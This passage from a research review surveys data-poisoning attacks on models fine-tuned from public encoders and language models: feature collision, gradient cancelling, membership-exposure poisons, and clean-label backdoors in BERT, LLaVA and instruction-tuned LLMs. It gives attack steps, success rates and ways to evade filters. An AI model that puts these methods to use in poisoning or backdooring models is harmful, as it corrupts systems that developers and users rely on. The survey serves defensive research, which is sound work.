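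In tests on CIFAR-10, the filter removed 799 of 800 feature-collision poisons, along with 0.6% of the clean images. It removed all 510 convex-polytope poisons, along with 4.3% of the clean images. No attack succeeded after filtering.

Han and colleagues tested the same filter against attackers who knew the frozen encoder, and it caught far fewer poisons. On average, it removed between 34 and 219 of the 500, depending on the attack and the pixel limit, along with about 187 clean pictures. Still, the bullseye attack's success rate fell from 95–100% to 0–20%, and feature collision's fell from 15–35% to 0–10%. Removing some of the poisons can evidently be enough, perhaps because the rest no longer surround the target or are too few to move the boundary. But each rate comes from only 20 trials, and the firm would still be training on hundreds of poisons.

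The filter also needs enough clean examples near the target. If the firm has only eight photos of knives and the seller plants twenty saucepans among them, the saucepans can win the vote. Aghakhani and colleagues found that poisons usually escape the filter when they outnumber the clean examples of the target's class. To address this, Peri and colleagues copy the examples of small classes until every class is the same size. With five poisons, this made the filter work almost perfectly, however small the target's class was.

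Copying can't help if the target belongs to none of the classes in the training data. Aghakhani and colleagues tested this case with pictures of flowers as targets, for a classifier whose classes included ships and frogs but no flowers. Setting k to 50 had stopped all attacks for an ordinary target, but 66% of the attacks with flowers still succeeded. Stopping them all required a k above 150, which also removed 45 clean examples from a training set of about 500. A seller whose banned item is unlike anything in the firm's photos would have the same advantage.

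None of these tests used poisons designed to get past the filter. The seller could run the filter on similar photos and keep adjusting the poisons. Aghakhani and colleagues suggest that an attacker could add extra poisons close to the existing ones so that they vote for each other. Peri and colleagues acknowledge that their filter relies on how poisons from these two attacks cluster in feature space and may be less effective against other attacks. The polytope condition doesn't require every poison to lie among the knives.

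It does prevent the seller from hiding all of the poisons, however. A head trained on clean data gives the knife photo a negative score. If the knife lies in the polytope, its score is a weighted average of the poisons' scores, so at least one poison must have a negative score too. That poison is a picture labelled "permitted" that a clean head would classify as "prohibited". The firm can't get a clean head from the poisoned data, but it could train one on a smaller set of photos from a source it trusts and look for pictures whose labels differ from that head's predictions. Some of the differences would be ordinary mistakes, and the check might miss the other poisons.

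The firm could also run its filter on a different encoder from the one it trains on, but the best choice can depend on the attack. *TraceGuard* (2026) tests a filter that uses public encoders to check pictures and their captions. With one version of CLIP, the filter caught every poison from an attack called BadCLIP++ but none from a different attack. With another version, it caught only 1% of the BadCLIP++ poisons but 99.58% of the others. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect can't tell which encoder to use, while an attacker can test poisons against all the public ones.

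Han and colleagues instead trained their own network to compare pictures. An attacker who lacks its weights can't directly compute the similarity score it will give two pictures. Their filter compares each training example with 22 that an expert has already checked, including two confirmed poisons. On CIFAR-10, it removed at least 489 of the 500 poisons on average in every feature-collision and bullseye test, and none of those attacks succeeded afterwards. On TinyImageNet, where the victims trained whole networks from scratch, it removed only 126 of 250 bullseye poisons on average, and 10% of the attacks still succeeded, compared with 30% without a defence. But the filter can't be used until someone finds the two poisons, and Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisons with altered features and correct labels. They also note that an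 attacker could make the poisons less alike, which would weaken them somewhat, but they leave testing this to future work.

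## Can a known encoder also be used to ruin accuracy or expose training data?

The seller wants the firm's classifier to misclassify one photo. A rival marketplace might want it to misclassify as many photos as possible, and someone else might want to find out which photos the firm trained on. All three can download the same encoder, but it helps some of them more than others.

### Cancelling the gradient

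*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) studies attacks meant to lower accuracy on all test images. The victim freezes a pretrained encoder and trains a linear head on it, while the attacker adds poisoned examples to the clean training data.

The attacker first picks a bad head ŵ and then looks for poisons that make training end there. Training changes the head's weights by following the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss (the training error) changes, and it settles where the gradient is zero. If L is the loss, D the clean data and P the poisons, the attacker needs

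∇L(D; ŵ) + ∇L(P; ŵ) = 0,

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the head's weights. The clean data pulls the head away from ŵ, and the poisons have to pull back equally hard. Lu and colleagues call this gradient cancelling. It suits a frozen encoder because the usual loss for a linear head has no false valleys, so a head with zero gradient is a head that full training would reach.

In a model with a single weight w, an attacker who uses fewer poisons has to make each one more extreme. Suppose the loss on an example x is ½(w − x)², so its gradient is w − x, and there are 100 clean examples at x = 0. Clean training gives w = 0. To make training end at w = 1, the attacker has to cancel the total clean gradient at that point, which is 100. Four poisons at x = 26 do this, since 4 × (1 − 26) = −100. With 100 poisons, x = 2 is enough.

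The attack has three stages:

1. **Choose a bad head.** The attacker trains a head on the clean data and then shifts its weights by a limited amount in a direction that raises the loss.
2. **Find features that cancel.** The attacker ignores images for now and searches for a set of feature lists Z that makes ½‖∇L(D; ŵ) + ∇L(Z; ŵ)‖² as small as possible.
3. **Find images with those features.** For each feature list z in Z, the attacker takes the training image u whose features are nearest and searches for the image x that minimises ½‖φ(x) − z‖² + (β/2)‖x − u‖².

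Lu and colleagues call the last step feature matching. It is feature collision with z in place of the target's features. The poison keeps u's label, and a larger β keeps the poison closer to u.

### How far accuracy fell

Lu and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with 1,500 poisons, equal to 3% of its 50,000 training images. The encoders were a ResNet-18 pretrained on the same images and a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. They also tried a one-stage version that adjusts the images directly until the gradients cancel. The table gives the fall in test accuracy in percentage points.

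| What the attacker adds | CIFAR-10 encoder (89.71% when clean) | ImageNet encoder (93.03% when clean) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the bad head replaces the trained one | 36.71 | 43.50 |
| Poisoned features, inserted directly | 36.61 | 43.02 |
| Images from the one-stage version, no limits | 29.54 | 39.35 |
| Images from the one-stage version, with limits | 2.50 | 4.40 |
| Feature matching, β = 0.25 | 6.30 | 21.53 |
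| Feature matching, β = 0.1 | 12.44 | 33.45 |

Without limits on the images, the one-stage version nearly reached the bad head, but its images were noise. Their values were about 290 times as large as those of clean images for the ImageNet encoder and 100 times as large for the other, too large for ordinary image files to store. Limits that kept the values in the normal range and penalised distance from the original picture removed almost all of the damage.

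Feature matching seems to do much better on the ImageNet encoder, but a minority of its images were also abnormal. Unusually large values appeared in 181 of the 1,500 poisons at β = 0.25 and in 274 at β = 0.1. When Lu and colleagues removed these images before training, the fall in accuracy shrank from 21.53 to 7.21 points at β = 0.25 and from 33.45 to 6.65 points at β = 0.1. Removing them may also have made the remaining poisons less effective, since the attacker had designed the features as a set.

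In *SaTML Rebuttal*, their replies to the conference's reviewers, Lu and colleagues report that Sever, a subtler defence that removes the training examples with the most unusual gradients, caught less. On the CIFAR-10 encoder, it cut the damage from the unlimited images from 29.54 points to 1.10. It cut the damage from feature matching at β = 0.25 only from 6.30 points to 5.60, which suggests that realistic poisons are hard to remove, though they do little harm even without the defence.

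Results with other encoders and data were similar. With the image encoder of a ResNet-50 version of CLIP, feature matching lowered accuracy by 7.05 points after abnormal images were removed. The largest drop was 15.33 points, from 79.12%, on PatchCamelyon, a collection of tissue scans with two labels. The victim had 5,000 training images and the attacker had 150 poisons. Lu and colleagues suspect that the victim was more vulnerable because tissue scans are so different from the encoder's pretraining data. The marketplace firm has a training set of about the same size and also uses two labels, but its photos are much closer to an encoder's usual pretraining data.

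Damage grew much more slowly than the number of poisons. Against a vision transformer, a newer type of encoder, the damage after removing abnormal images rose from 6.33 points with 1,500 poisons to 19.27 points with 50,000, which made up half of the training set.

### Why realistic images fail

The attacker's difficulty is evidently in finding realistic images that have the poisoned features. When inserted directly, these features brought the head almost exactly to the attacker's target, and they were not much larger than ordinary features.

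Lu and colleagues found that keeping the poisoned images realistic weakened the attack more with a frozen encoder than when the victim trains the whole network. At the same 3% budget, it reduced the effect of gradient cancelling by 27 points on the CIFAR-10 encoder, compared with about 10 points in earlier work on whole networks. They can't fully explain the difference, given that small changes to an image are known to move its features a long way, and they call for more study. They also trained a decoder to turn features back into images, but the features of the resulting images were far from the intended ones, and the images lowered accuracy by only 4 to 5 points.

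*SaTML Rebuttal* points out that targeted attacks show the opposite pattern, becoming easier when the encoder is frozen. A likely reason is that the seller aims for the features of a real photo, so at least one natural image is known to have them, whereas there may be no natural-looking image with the features that cancel a gradient. The seller also needs to move the boundary only near the knife, where there may be few clean photos, while the rival has to overcome the influence of the entire training set.

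The attacker in these tests knew all the training data, which the first two stages both use. An attacker with only the checkpoint would have to estimate the clean gradient from similar photos. A few thousand photos might give a decent estimate, because the gradient is an average over many examples, but Lu and colleagues didn't test this. Their figures are therefore an upper bound on how well these methods would work for an attacker who knows the encoder but not the data.

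Knowing the encoder still made the attack much stronger. When Lu and colleagues used the unlimited poisons made for the ResNet-18 against a victim with a pretrained ResNet-50, accuracy fell by 6.23 points, compared with 29.54 for a victim with the ResNet-18.

### Altering every image

Some indiscriminate attacks alter the entire training set. Researchers mostly design them to protect people who publish photos but don't want others to train on them, and call the altered photos unlearnable examples. The best-known method, by Huang and colleagues, adds faint noise that makes each image very easy to fit. A network trained from random weights learns to recognise the noise instead of the objects, so it fails on clean images.

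Huang and colleagues reduced such a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 18.89%. When Lu and colleagues tried the method on a victim with a frozen ImageNet encoder, accuracy fell only from 93.03% to 85.15%, even though they prepared the noise on the same encoder. The encoder already separates the classes, so noise that makes an image easier to fit may push the image's features further towards its own class. A head trained on such features would still classify most clean images correctly.

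Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*. They found that pretrained, frozen early layers produce nearly identical features for clean and altered images. Pretrained early layers respond mainly to the broad shapes of natural images, while the noise is mostly fine detail, so little of it reaches the layers that the victim trains.

Poisoning noise lowers a victim's accuracy more when the attacker optimises it on the weights from which the victim starts. When Wang and colleagues did this with ImageNet weights, the victim's accuracy fell to 28%, compared with 45% or more for victims that started from other weights. These victims froze only some layers, so the figures don't apply directly to a frozen encoder with a new head.

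An attack with a different objective can depend less on the exact checkpoint. BAIT, the method introduced in *When Priors Backfire* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), adjusts a separate noise pattern for each class until adding it to an image of another class changes the prediction to the noise's class. When victims trained every weight of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on images with this noise, their accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 14.40%, compared with 61.82% under Huang and colleagues' method and 84.10% on clean data. The same noise also reduced accuracy to 20.58% for a victim model pretrained on CIFAR-100 instead of ImageNet.

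But BAIT works only if the attacker alters nearly every image. When Li and colleagues left 10% of the images clean, accuracy rose to 71.88%, slightly more than the 67.57% from training on those clean images alone. Someone who publishes a whole dataset could use this method, but the rival couldn't, because they can only add photos to the firm's collection.

### Making training examples easier to detect

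Membership inference means working out whether a particular example was in a model's training set. If a hospital trains a model on the records of patients with a certain disease, learning that someone's record was among them reveals that person's diagnosis. Models tend to be more confident about their training examples than about new ones, and the usual test relies on this difference.

*Amplifying Membership Exposure via Data Poisoning* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2022) used poisons to widen this gap for one chosen class. The simple version of the attack adds mislabelled pictures of that class. If the training set contains aeroplanes labelled as cats and frogs, general features of aeroplanes no longer predict the label, and the head has to memorise individual pictures to fit them all.

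The clean-label version gets the same effect from correctly labelled pictures, and for this the attacker needs the encoder. The attacker takes a picture x of some other class and a picture u of the chosen class, and searches for the x′ that minimises

‖φ(x′) − φ(u)‖, with no pixel changed by more than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255.

x′ still looks like a cat to a person, but its features are those of an aeroplane. The attacker repeats this with many pairs. Each poison has to match the features of a real picture, as in the seller's attack. No step uses the victim's data.

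In the CIFAR-10 tests, the victim had 10,000 training images, 1,000 per class, and the attacker added 1,000 more. About 900 of these were altered pictures from other classes, and the rest were ordinary pictures of the chosen class, which kept the labels balanced. The victim used a frozen ResNet-50 with a two-layer head. Chen and colleagues measured exposure by AUC, the probability that a random training example gets a higher membership score than a random new one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The clean-label poisons raised the AUC from 0.597 to 0.861, and the mislabelled ones raised it to 0.930. The clean-label poisons lowered test accuracy only from 84.8% to 83.8%, so the victim would be unlikely to notice.

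However, AUC is an average over all examples, and an attacker who wants to know about one patient needs few false alarms. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of new examples, the test detected 1.73% of the training examples after clean-label poisoning, compared with 1.06% before. Chen and colleagues also tried a stronger inference test that compares the victim with 128 of the attacker's own models. Its AUC rose less, from 0.583 to 0.679, and its detection rate at the same 1% threshold didn't improve. On the medical images of PatchCamelyon, the ordinary test's AUC rose only from 0.543 to 0.611. The poisons make a class leak more on average, but these results don't show that an attacker can confidently identify individual members.

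Chen and colleagues generously assume that the attacker, who doesn't know the training data, has 10,000 other images from the same source. When they replaced these with pictures of aeroplanes or cats from another dataset, STL-10, even the mislabelled poisons changed the AUC by between −0.017 and +0.066, depending on the encoder. An attacker who has the right encoder may therefore still fail without images from the same source as the training data.

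Several other attacks expose training data without access to the victim's weights. *Truth Serum* (2022) adds one to sixteen mislabelled copies of a chosen example to the training data, and its attacks improve membership inference by one to two orders of magnitude. The attacker needs no encoder to copy an example, but must already have the example and control the labels.

With language models, an attacker can go further and recover training text. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, the attacker used 50 poisons that paired requests such as "provide a question about matrices" with questions the attacker had written. These trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer such requests with questions from its training data, and the share of other people's questions that the attacker could recover almost word for word rose from 2.38% to 8.84%. The attacker used a small Google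 model as the surrogate. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) targets secrets in a known format, such as social security numbers in a form. Its poisons, computed on a surrogate with the victim's architecture, make the model assign a low probability to nearby wrong numbers, so the true number stands out. The attack extracted up to 86% of the secrets.

The known encoder is thus most useful to an attacker who can't control the labels, and that attacker is also the easiest to stop. Early stopping ends training once accuracy on held-out data no longer improves. In Chen and colleagues' ResNet-50 test, it cut the AUC after clean-label poisoning from 0.861 to 0.569 with no loss of accuracy. Many firms already use early stopping for other reasons. Updating the encoder along with the head had a similar effect. The AUC was then 0.592 with clean-label poisons and 0.584 without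 any.

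## How much of the advantage survives when more than the head is trained?

Suppose the marketplace firm fine-tunes CLIP's whole image encoder on its photos instead of training only a new head. The seller still knows the encoder's starting weights, but training on the firm's photos, including the seller's poisons, now changes the features on which the seller based the attack. Whether the poisons still work depends partly on how far the features move, but mostly on whether the features of the poisons and the knife photo move together.

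### How training moves the features

Let φ(x; θ) be the features of picture x when the encoder has weights θ. Fine-tuning changes the downloaded weights θ₀ by some amount Δ. For small Δ,

φ(x; θ₀ + Δ) ≈ φ(x; θ₀) + J(x)Δ.

J(x) lists how fast each feature of x changes as each weight changes. The seller can compute φ(x; θ₀) and J(x) from the public file, but not Δ, which depends on the firm's photos, settings and random seed.

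Δ is usually small. The encoder already produces useful features, so people fine-tune it briefly and in small steps. Zhu and colleagues, for example, used a learning rate (step size) of 0.1 when their victims trained only a head, but 0.0001 when they trained the whole network. The features of most pictures should therefore stay close to those the checkpoint produced.

A poison is an exception because its label doesn't fit its features. If a training step uses picture z, it changes the features of any picture x by about

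−η K(x, z) g, where K(x, z) = J(x)J(z)ᵀ.

Here η is the learning rate, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to z's features. K(x, z) measures how strongly training on z moves x's features. If z is a clean photo that the network already classifies confidently and correctly, g is small. If z is the poison, a saucepan picture with the features of a knife and the label "permitted", g is large, and the step moves the poison's features back towards those of other permitted goods. The knife photo's features move the same way only to the extent that K links the two pictures. As they move, the features of the firm's clean knife photos tend to move too, and training on those photos, which are labelled "prohibited", then counteracts the shift.

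Training the encoder can undo a perfect collision. Suppose a picture consists of two numbers, (a, b), and the encoder computes one feature, v₁a + v₂b, with starting weights v₁ = v₂ = 1. The knife is (3, 1) and the poison is (1, 3), so both have a feature of 4. The head classifies any picture with a feature above 3.2 as prohibited. Training on the poison lowers v₁ and v₂ in proportion to the poison's own numbers, 1 and 3. When the weights reach 0.9 and 0.7, the poison's feature is 3.0, so the network classifies it as permitted. The knife's feature is 3.4, so it is still classified as prohibited and the attack has failed. With a frozen encoder, the two pictures would have kept the same feature, and any head would have classified them the same way.

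The first-order formula is exact in this example because the feature is a linear function of the weights. In a real network, J(x) changes with the weights, but the formula treats it as fixed and leaves out terms that grow with the square of Δ. The formula becomes less accurate with a higher learning rate, longer training, or data so unlike the pretraining data that the encoder has to change a lot.

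Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, base their theory on a version of K computed for the network's output, known as the neural tangent kernel. This kernel stays constant during training only in the limit of infinitely wide layers. They applied the theory to LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a network's weight matrices and trains a small correction to each. The theory implied that starting the corrections from smaller random values would make a model more vulnerable to mislabelled data. In their experiments, the size of those values made almost no difference to the model's vulnerability. They suggest that the prediction failed because real weights, and therefore the kernel, change during fine-tuning.

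### Pulling the target along

Shafahi and colleagues tested feature collision on a small version of AlexNet, an early image network, with every layer trainable and the starting weights known to the attacker. A single poisoned image, an altered frog, failed because training moved its features back to those of other frogs and left the target, an aeroplane, among the aeroplanes. The head's boundary barely rotated, compared with 23 degrees in the frozen-encoder test.

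To keep the features of the two pictures close during training, they blended a faint copy of the target into each poison. Because the poison then contains some of the target's pixels, training on it has a stronger effect on the target. In the two-number example, a 30% overlay turns the poison into (1.6, 2.4). Its feature is still 4, but training that lowers it to 3.0 now lowers the knife's feature to 3.13. That is below the threshold of 3.2, so the attack succeeds without any change to the head.

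The attack also used a different original picture for each poison. The network can learn to recognise one altered frog, but it has more difficulty learning features that separate the target from 50 different altered frogs that all contain traces of it. With 50 poisons and a 30% overlay, the network classified a target bird as a dog in about 60% of 30 trials. The success rate rose with more poisons and fell with a fainter overlay. When the targets were aeroplanes and the poisons were frogs, the attack succeeded on 53% of randomly chosen aeroplanes and 70% of the 50 aeroplanes that the clean network had classified correctly but with the least confidence.

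Shafahi and colleagues ran an illustrative test on one aeroplane image, and the attack failed when they left out any one of the overlay, the feature collision or the variety of original pictures. The starting weights therefore helped, since the attacker needs them to compute the collision. But the overlay and the variety were also necessary, and they require no knowledge of the model.

The overlay also makes the poisons easier to spot. Shafahi and colleagues consider a 30% overlay hard to recognise in many CIFAR-10 pictures, but they acknowledge that the frog poisons don't always look clean, and a 50% overlay is noticeable. An overlaid knife would probably be easier to see in the marketplace's larger photos. The researchers suggest hiding the target in the background instead, for example by adding an aeroplane to the sky behind a frog. That wouldn't help the seller much, because the firm's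 staff would probably label a kitchen scene with a banned knife in it "prohibited".

The setting also favoured the attacker because the starting network had already trained on the same clean data for 200 passes and classified all of it correctly. The clean pictures therefore changed the network little, and the poisons caused most of the movement. A firm that fine-tunes CLIP on photos outside its training data would cause more movement that the seller can't predict.

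### Attacking several layers at once

Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that larger networks are harder to poison in this way. Their victims fine-tuned every weight on 500 CIFAR-10 images, including five poisoned pictures of ships meant to make the network classify a particular frog image as a ship. When the poisons surrounded the frog only in the last layer's features, almost no attack succeeded. The success rate was zero for ResNet50, although the attacker's surrogates included networks of that design. It was highest for the smaller ResNet18, which the surrogates didn't include. Networks that generalise well were more vulnerable with a frozen encoder, but with full fine-tuning they seem better at separating the poisons from the target.

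Zhu and colleagues then split each surrogate into blocks of layers and optimised the poisons to surround the frog in the features at the end of every block. They expected the frog to be easier to draw away from its own class in the earlier blocks, whose features separate the classes less well. Optimising over all the blocks raised the success rate above 60% on every architecture among the surrogates. The attack still rarely worked on GoogLeNet, whose design differs more from those of the surrogates.

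These victims didn't share a checkpoint with the attacker, even where the architecture matched. An attacker with the victim's starting weights could add them to the surrogates and would probably do better, but Zhu and colleagues didn't test this. Their attacker also had advantages that a checkpoint doesn't provide, including surrogates trained on the same dataset as the victims and poisons made from images in the victim's fine-tuning set.

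Neither experiment measures how much the right checkpoint adds under full fine-tuning. That would require testing the same poisons on victims that start from the attacker's checkpoint and on victims that start from other checkpoints. Wang and colleagues' comparison comes close. Their indiscriminate noise did much more damage when it matched the victim's starting weights, but these victims froze some layers. Chen and colleagues' clean-label poisons for membership inference did almost nothing once the victim updated its encoder, even though they were made with the victim's starting weights.

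### Planning for the movement in text encoders

An attacker can also account for the changing weights when designing the poison. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (Wallace, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) did this against RoBERTa, a text encoder closely related to BERT. The poison was meant to make a sentiment classifier label negative sentences as positive whenever they contained a chosen phrase, such as "James Bond: No Time to Die".

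Their method simulates one training step and measures its effect on the attacker's goal. Let A be a set of sentences with the phrase and the labels the attacker wants. To first order, a step on the poisons P changes the loss on A by

−η ∇L(A) · ∇L(P),

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's weights. The attack benefits most when the two gradients point the same way, because training on the poisons then also teaches the model the attacker's answers. The poisons don't have to match the features of the target sentences. To find them, Wallace and colleagues started from negative sentences that contained the phrase, labelled them positive, and replaced words one at a time until none of the phrase's own words remained. A victim who searches the training data for "James Bond" finds nothing.

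They added 50 such poisons to 67,439 training examples and fine-tuned RoBERTa Base. The poisoned model classified 49% of the negative test sentences about the film as positive, while its accuracy on ordinary sentences fell only from 94.8% to 94.7%. The success rate varied across the three phrases they tried.

The attacker didn't know the victim's final weights. Wallace and colleagues optimised the poisons on several clean surrogates, trained with different seeds and stopped at different points, and then tested the poisons on newly trained victims. The sentiment models were all fine-tuned from RoBERTa Base, so attacker and victim shared their starting weights. This resembles the near white-box case, but the attacker also knew something about the victim's dataset and chose the poisons' labels. One poison, a garbled sentence ending in "is a big fat waste of time", is labelled "positive", so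 a person checking labels would probably reject it. The method suits data that nobody checks, such as emails users have marked as spam.

A simpler attack, which kept the phrase in the poisons and needs no model, succeeded 100% of the time with 50 poisons for all three phrases. Access to surrogates therefore made the poisons harder to find but considerably less effective.

Wallace and colleagues didn't test whether the poisons work on other architectures or other pretrained checkpoints, but they argue that an attacker can probably guess the victim's architecture. They also attacked a translation model that started from random weights, to make it translate the German for "iced coffee" as "hot coffee". With up to 150 poisons, which could contain the word "coffee", the success rate exceeded 40%. This kind of attack evidently doesn't require shared pretrained weights if the attacker can train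 similar models on similar data. But the tasks in the translation and RoBERTa experiments differ too much to show how much the shared RoBERTa weights helped.

The RoBERTa model behaved somewhat like Shafahi and colleagues' network, in that poisoning moved some of the film sentences across the decision boundary. Before poisoning, many of the poisons were further from the film sentences in feature space than ordinary training examples were, so feature collision can't be the whole explanation.

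Stopping training early reduced the attack's success, because the model learned the ordinary task faster than it learned from the poisons. Small updates help the attacker by keeping the features predictable, but they also give the poisons less time to affect the model. Stopping early also reduces accuracy somewhat, and a victim who doesn't know about the attack can't tell when to stop.

Finding the poisons was laborious. When a language model was used to rank 6,970 training sentences by how unnatural they were, only 18 of the 50 poisons were in the first 622. Ranking by distance to the misclassified film sentences put 42 in the first 1,555, but this method requires the victim to have noticed which phrase causes the errors.

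### High success rates that say less about full fine-tuning

*Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports much higher success rates against BERT, using correctly labelled poisons. The attack swaps words for synonyms until a sentence's features are close to those of the target sentence. Words can't be adjusted gradually as pixels can, so the attack uses a genetic algorithm to combine the best versions. It succeeded 93% to 99% of the time on the smaller version of BERT, depending on the dataset, and about 40 poisons were enough on a set of film reviews.

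However, Gan and colleagues froze BERT's weights while the victim trained on the poisons, so training couldn't change the poisons' features. They also computed those features with a copy of BERT that they had fine-tuned on the victim's clean training data, which a near white-box attacker doesn't have. And they tuned the victim's learning rate, which a real attacker doesn't control, to make the attack succeed as often as possible without losing much accuracy on clean data.

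Other attacks succeed on fine-tuned BERT models by using a trigger, a signature that the attacker adds to the test input. In *Poison Attacks against Text Datasets with Conditional Adversarially Regularized Autoencoder*, Chan, Tay and colleagues (2020) poisoned 1% of the data and steered more than 80% of the victim's predictions on inputs with the trigger. They produced the poisons with a separate text generator, so the result isn't evidence that knowing BERT's weights helps. The attack also wouldn't help someone who can't alter the test input.

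The LoRA experiments of Liang and colleagues show that the training method can make a victim more or less vulnerable, whatever the attacker knows. LoRA changes each weight matrix W by adding a product BA, where A and B are much smaller matrices. The number of rows in A, called the rank, limits the directions in which W can change but not how far it can move in them, so a low-rank update can still be large.

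They trained BERT-large on six classification tasks. When they added a fixed trigger to some training sentences and changed the labels, LoRA resisted the backdoor better than full fine-tuning on most tasks, by up to 30% on two of them. When they flipped labels at random, LoRA lost more accuracy than full fine-tuning. Raising the rank made LoRA less resistant to the backdoor and more resistant to the flipped labels. They argue that a low rank leaves the model less room to learn a separate rule for the trigger, but also makes its decision surface too simple to cope with many wrong labels.

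Neither attack required the checkpoint. The results therefore can't settle whether LoRA makes it easier for an informed attacker to predict the victim's features.

### Models built on CLIP's image encoder

A victim can train far more than a head without changing the pretrained features that the attacker knows. This happens with many vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in text. LLaVA-1.5, for instance, passes the output of CLIP's image encoder to a language model. People who adapt such models usually freeze the image encoder and train the parts that follow it.

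In *Shadowcast*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024) attacked LLaVA-1.5. The victim froze the image encoder and trained the 7-billion-parameter language model with LoRA on 3,500 clean pictures with descriptions. In one test, the attacker wanted the model to identify Donald Trump as Joe Biden. Each poison paired a correct description with a photo of Biden altered so that its features resembled those of a photo of Trump. No pixel changed by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The attacker needed only the image encoder to make these changes.

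The guarantee for poisons that surround the target requires a linear head, so it doesn't apply to a language model. The reasoning behind feature collision still holds, because a language model must treat two pictures with identical features alike, however the victim trains it. If the features are only similar, the model could in principle learn to tell the pictures apart.

In practice, the attack usually worked. With 30 poisons, it succeeded over 60% of the time. With 50, the poisoned model named Biden in over 95% of the test photos of Trump, and mistook a car's "check engine" light for a low-fuel light in over 80% of the test photos of that light. The test photos were new and had not been used to make the poisons, so the attack changed the model's answers about a whole subject, whereas the marketplace seller wants to change the label of only one photo.

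Xu, Yao and colleagues also made the model describe junk food as healthy and video games as good for children's physical health. The raw success rate for video games overstates the attack's effect, because a model trained on clean data already gave that answer for about half of the test pictures. The team repeated all four attacks on another vision-language model, MiniGPT-v2, and exceeded 50% success with about 50 poisons.

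The attacks often survived image processing that the attacker hadn't planned for. They remained effective when the victim randomly cropped and resized the training images. JPEG compression stopped only one of the four attacks from working well, and the attacks usually worked better when the attacker accounted for compression while making the poisons.

To test an attacker with the wrong checkpoint, they prepared poisons on MiniGPT-v2 or a third model, InstructBLIP, and used them against LLaVA-1.5. The three models have different image encoders. The attacks became weaker but generally still worked, and more poisons usually made them more successful. The exception was the junk-food attack with poisons made on MiniGPT-v2. Knowing the encoder therefore helps here but isn't required. The experiments don't cover a victim who also fine-tunes the image encoder. That fine-tuning could pull the poisons'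 features back, as it did in Shafahi and colleagues' tests.

*CBV* (2026) extends clean-label attacks to more models. It uses diffusion models, a kind of image generator, to make poisons that install a backdoor, and tests them on LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-v2, InstructBLIP and a Qwen vision-language model. The attack is more effective than the earlier clean-label method and about as effective as attacks that use mismatched pictures and text, while its poisons are much harder to notice.

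### Weaknesses that a finished model inherits

A fine-tuned model can inherit weaknesses from its checkpoint even if nobody poisons its training data. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) reports that CLIP's vulnerability to deliberately altered images affects the large vision-language models built on it. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) found that adversarial prompts made on a base language model work best on models fine-tuned from it. Both results concern inputs to a finished model rather than poisoned training data.

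A fine-tuned model can also inherit little of the original model's vulnerability. In *Bridging the Task Gap*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) compared CLIP with DenseCLIP, a version fine-tuned to locate objects in pictures. Faint changes to pictures, computed on CLIP, reduced the share for which CLIP ranked the right text first from 46.24% to 0.1%. The same altered pictures lowered DenseCLIP's detection score only from 24.0 to 20.3. Changes computed on DenseCLIP reduced its score to zero but lowered CLIP's matching rate only to 42.08%.

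These figures reflect more than feature drift, because the two models also perform different tasks and have different components after the encoder. Liu, Liang and colleagues suspect that changes made on DenseCLIP exploit details specific to locating objects. Attacking DenseCLIP first and then making smaller changes aimed at CLIP worked much better, lowering the two scores to 5.1 and 0.24%, but it requires both the fine-tuned model and the public one.

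A finished model's weights no longer change, so an altered picture that fools a checkpoint may also fool models fine-tuned from it if their training included nothing similar. A poison, however, is part of the training data. When the victim trains on it with its correct label, the network learns to classify it correctly. Shafahi and colleagues compare this to adversarial training, a defence in which developers deliberately train on altered pictures with correct labels. They blame the same effect for the failure of their attack when all 50 poisons came from a single frog.

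## What do the base weights add when the victim is a language model?

Suppose the marketplace firm also fine-tunes an open-weight language model to write product descriptions, using examples that sellers submit. One seller wants the model to insert a brand name into descriptions of other people's goods. This is easier than getting a knife photo misclassified, because the seller writes both the request and the response in each poisoned example and can put the behaviour they want the model to learn directly in the response.

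The base model's weights could still help in two ways. In rehearsal, the attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model on candidate poisons and checks whether they work. In optimisation, which requires the weights themselves, the attacker uses gradients to write or choose the poisons. Rehearsal requires only a way to train the model, which some companies sell as a service even for models whose weights are secret.

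### What works without the victim's weights

*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack meant to make versions of Google's T5 that learn many tasks from written instructions judge any text that mentions James Bond as positive. With 100 mislabelled examples spread over five training datasets, a 3-billion-parameter model misjudged 92.8% of negative texts about Bond, on 13 tasks that weren't in its training data. It misjudged 55.6% when the attack used 100 correctly labelled examples instead.

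A second attack aimed to spoil the model's answers on every task whenever the phrase appeared. It worked much better when the poisoned examples were spread over many tasks. When Wan and colleagues put 756 of them into two tasks, the phrase lowered the model's score by 10.6 points, only slightly more than the 8.1-point drop for a clean model. Spreading the same number over 36 tasks lowered the score by 43 to 46 points.

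The attacker lacked the victim's weights and used a related model to find promising sentences. With 100 mislabelled poisons, these sentences did better than random ones on tasks about toxic language (70.7% against 37.7%) but worse on sentiment tasks (69.2% against 83.8%).

*PoisonForge* is closer to the brand-name attack. Its poisons pair an ordinary creative-writing request, such as a title for a poem, with a response that mentions a chosen animal, place, name or year. GPT-4o writes the responses and another model scores how natural they sound, so the attacker never uses the victim's weights. The experiments added ten poisons to 1,000 clean examples. They covered over 200 configurations on 12 open-weight models from five families, with 2 to 32 billion parameters. The models put the chosen content into 38.8% of their poems on average, and 11 of the 12 exceeded 70% in their most vulnerable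 configuration. On unrelated tasks, the content appeared in fewer than 0.5% of responses on average.

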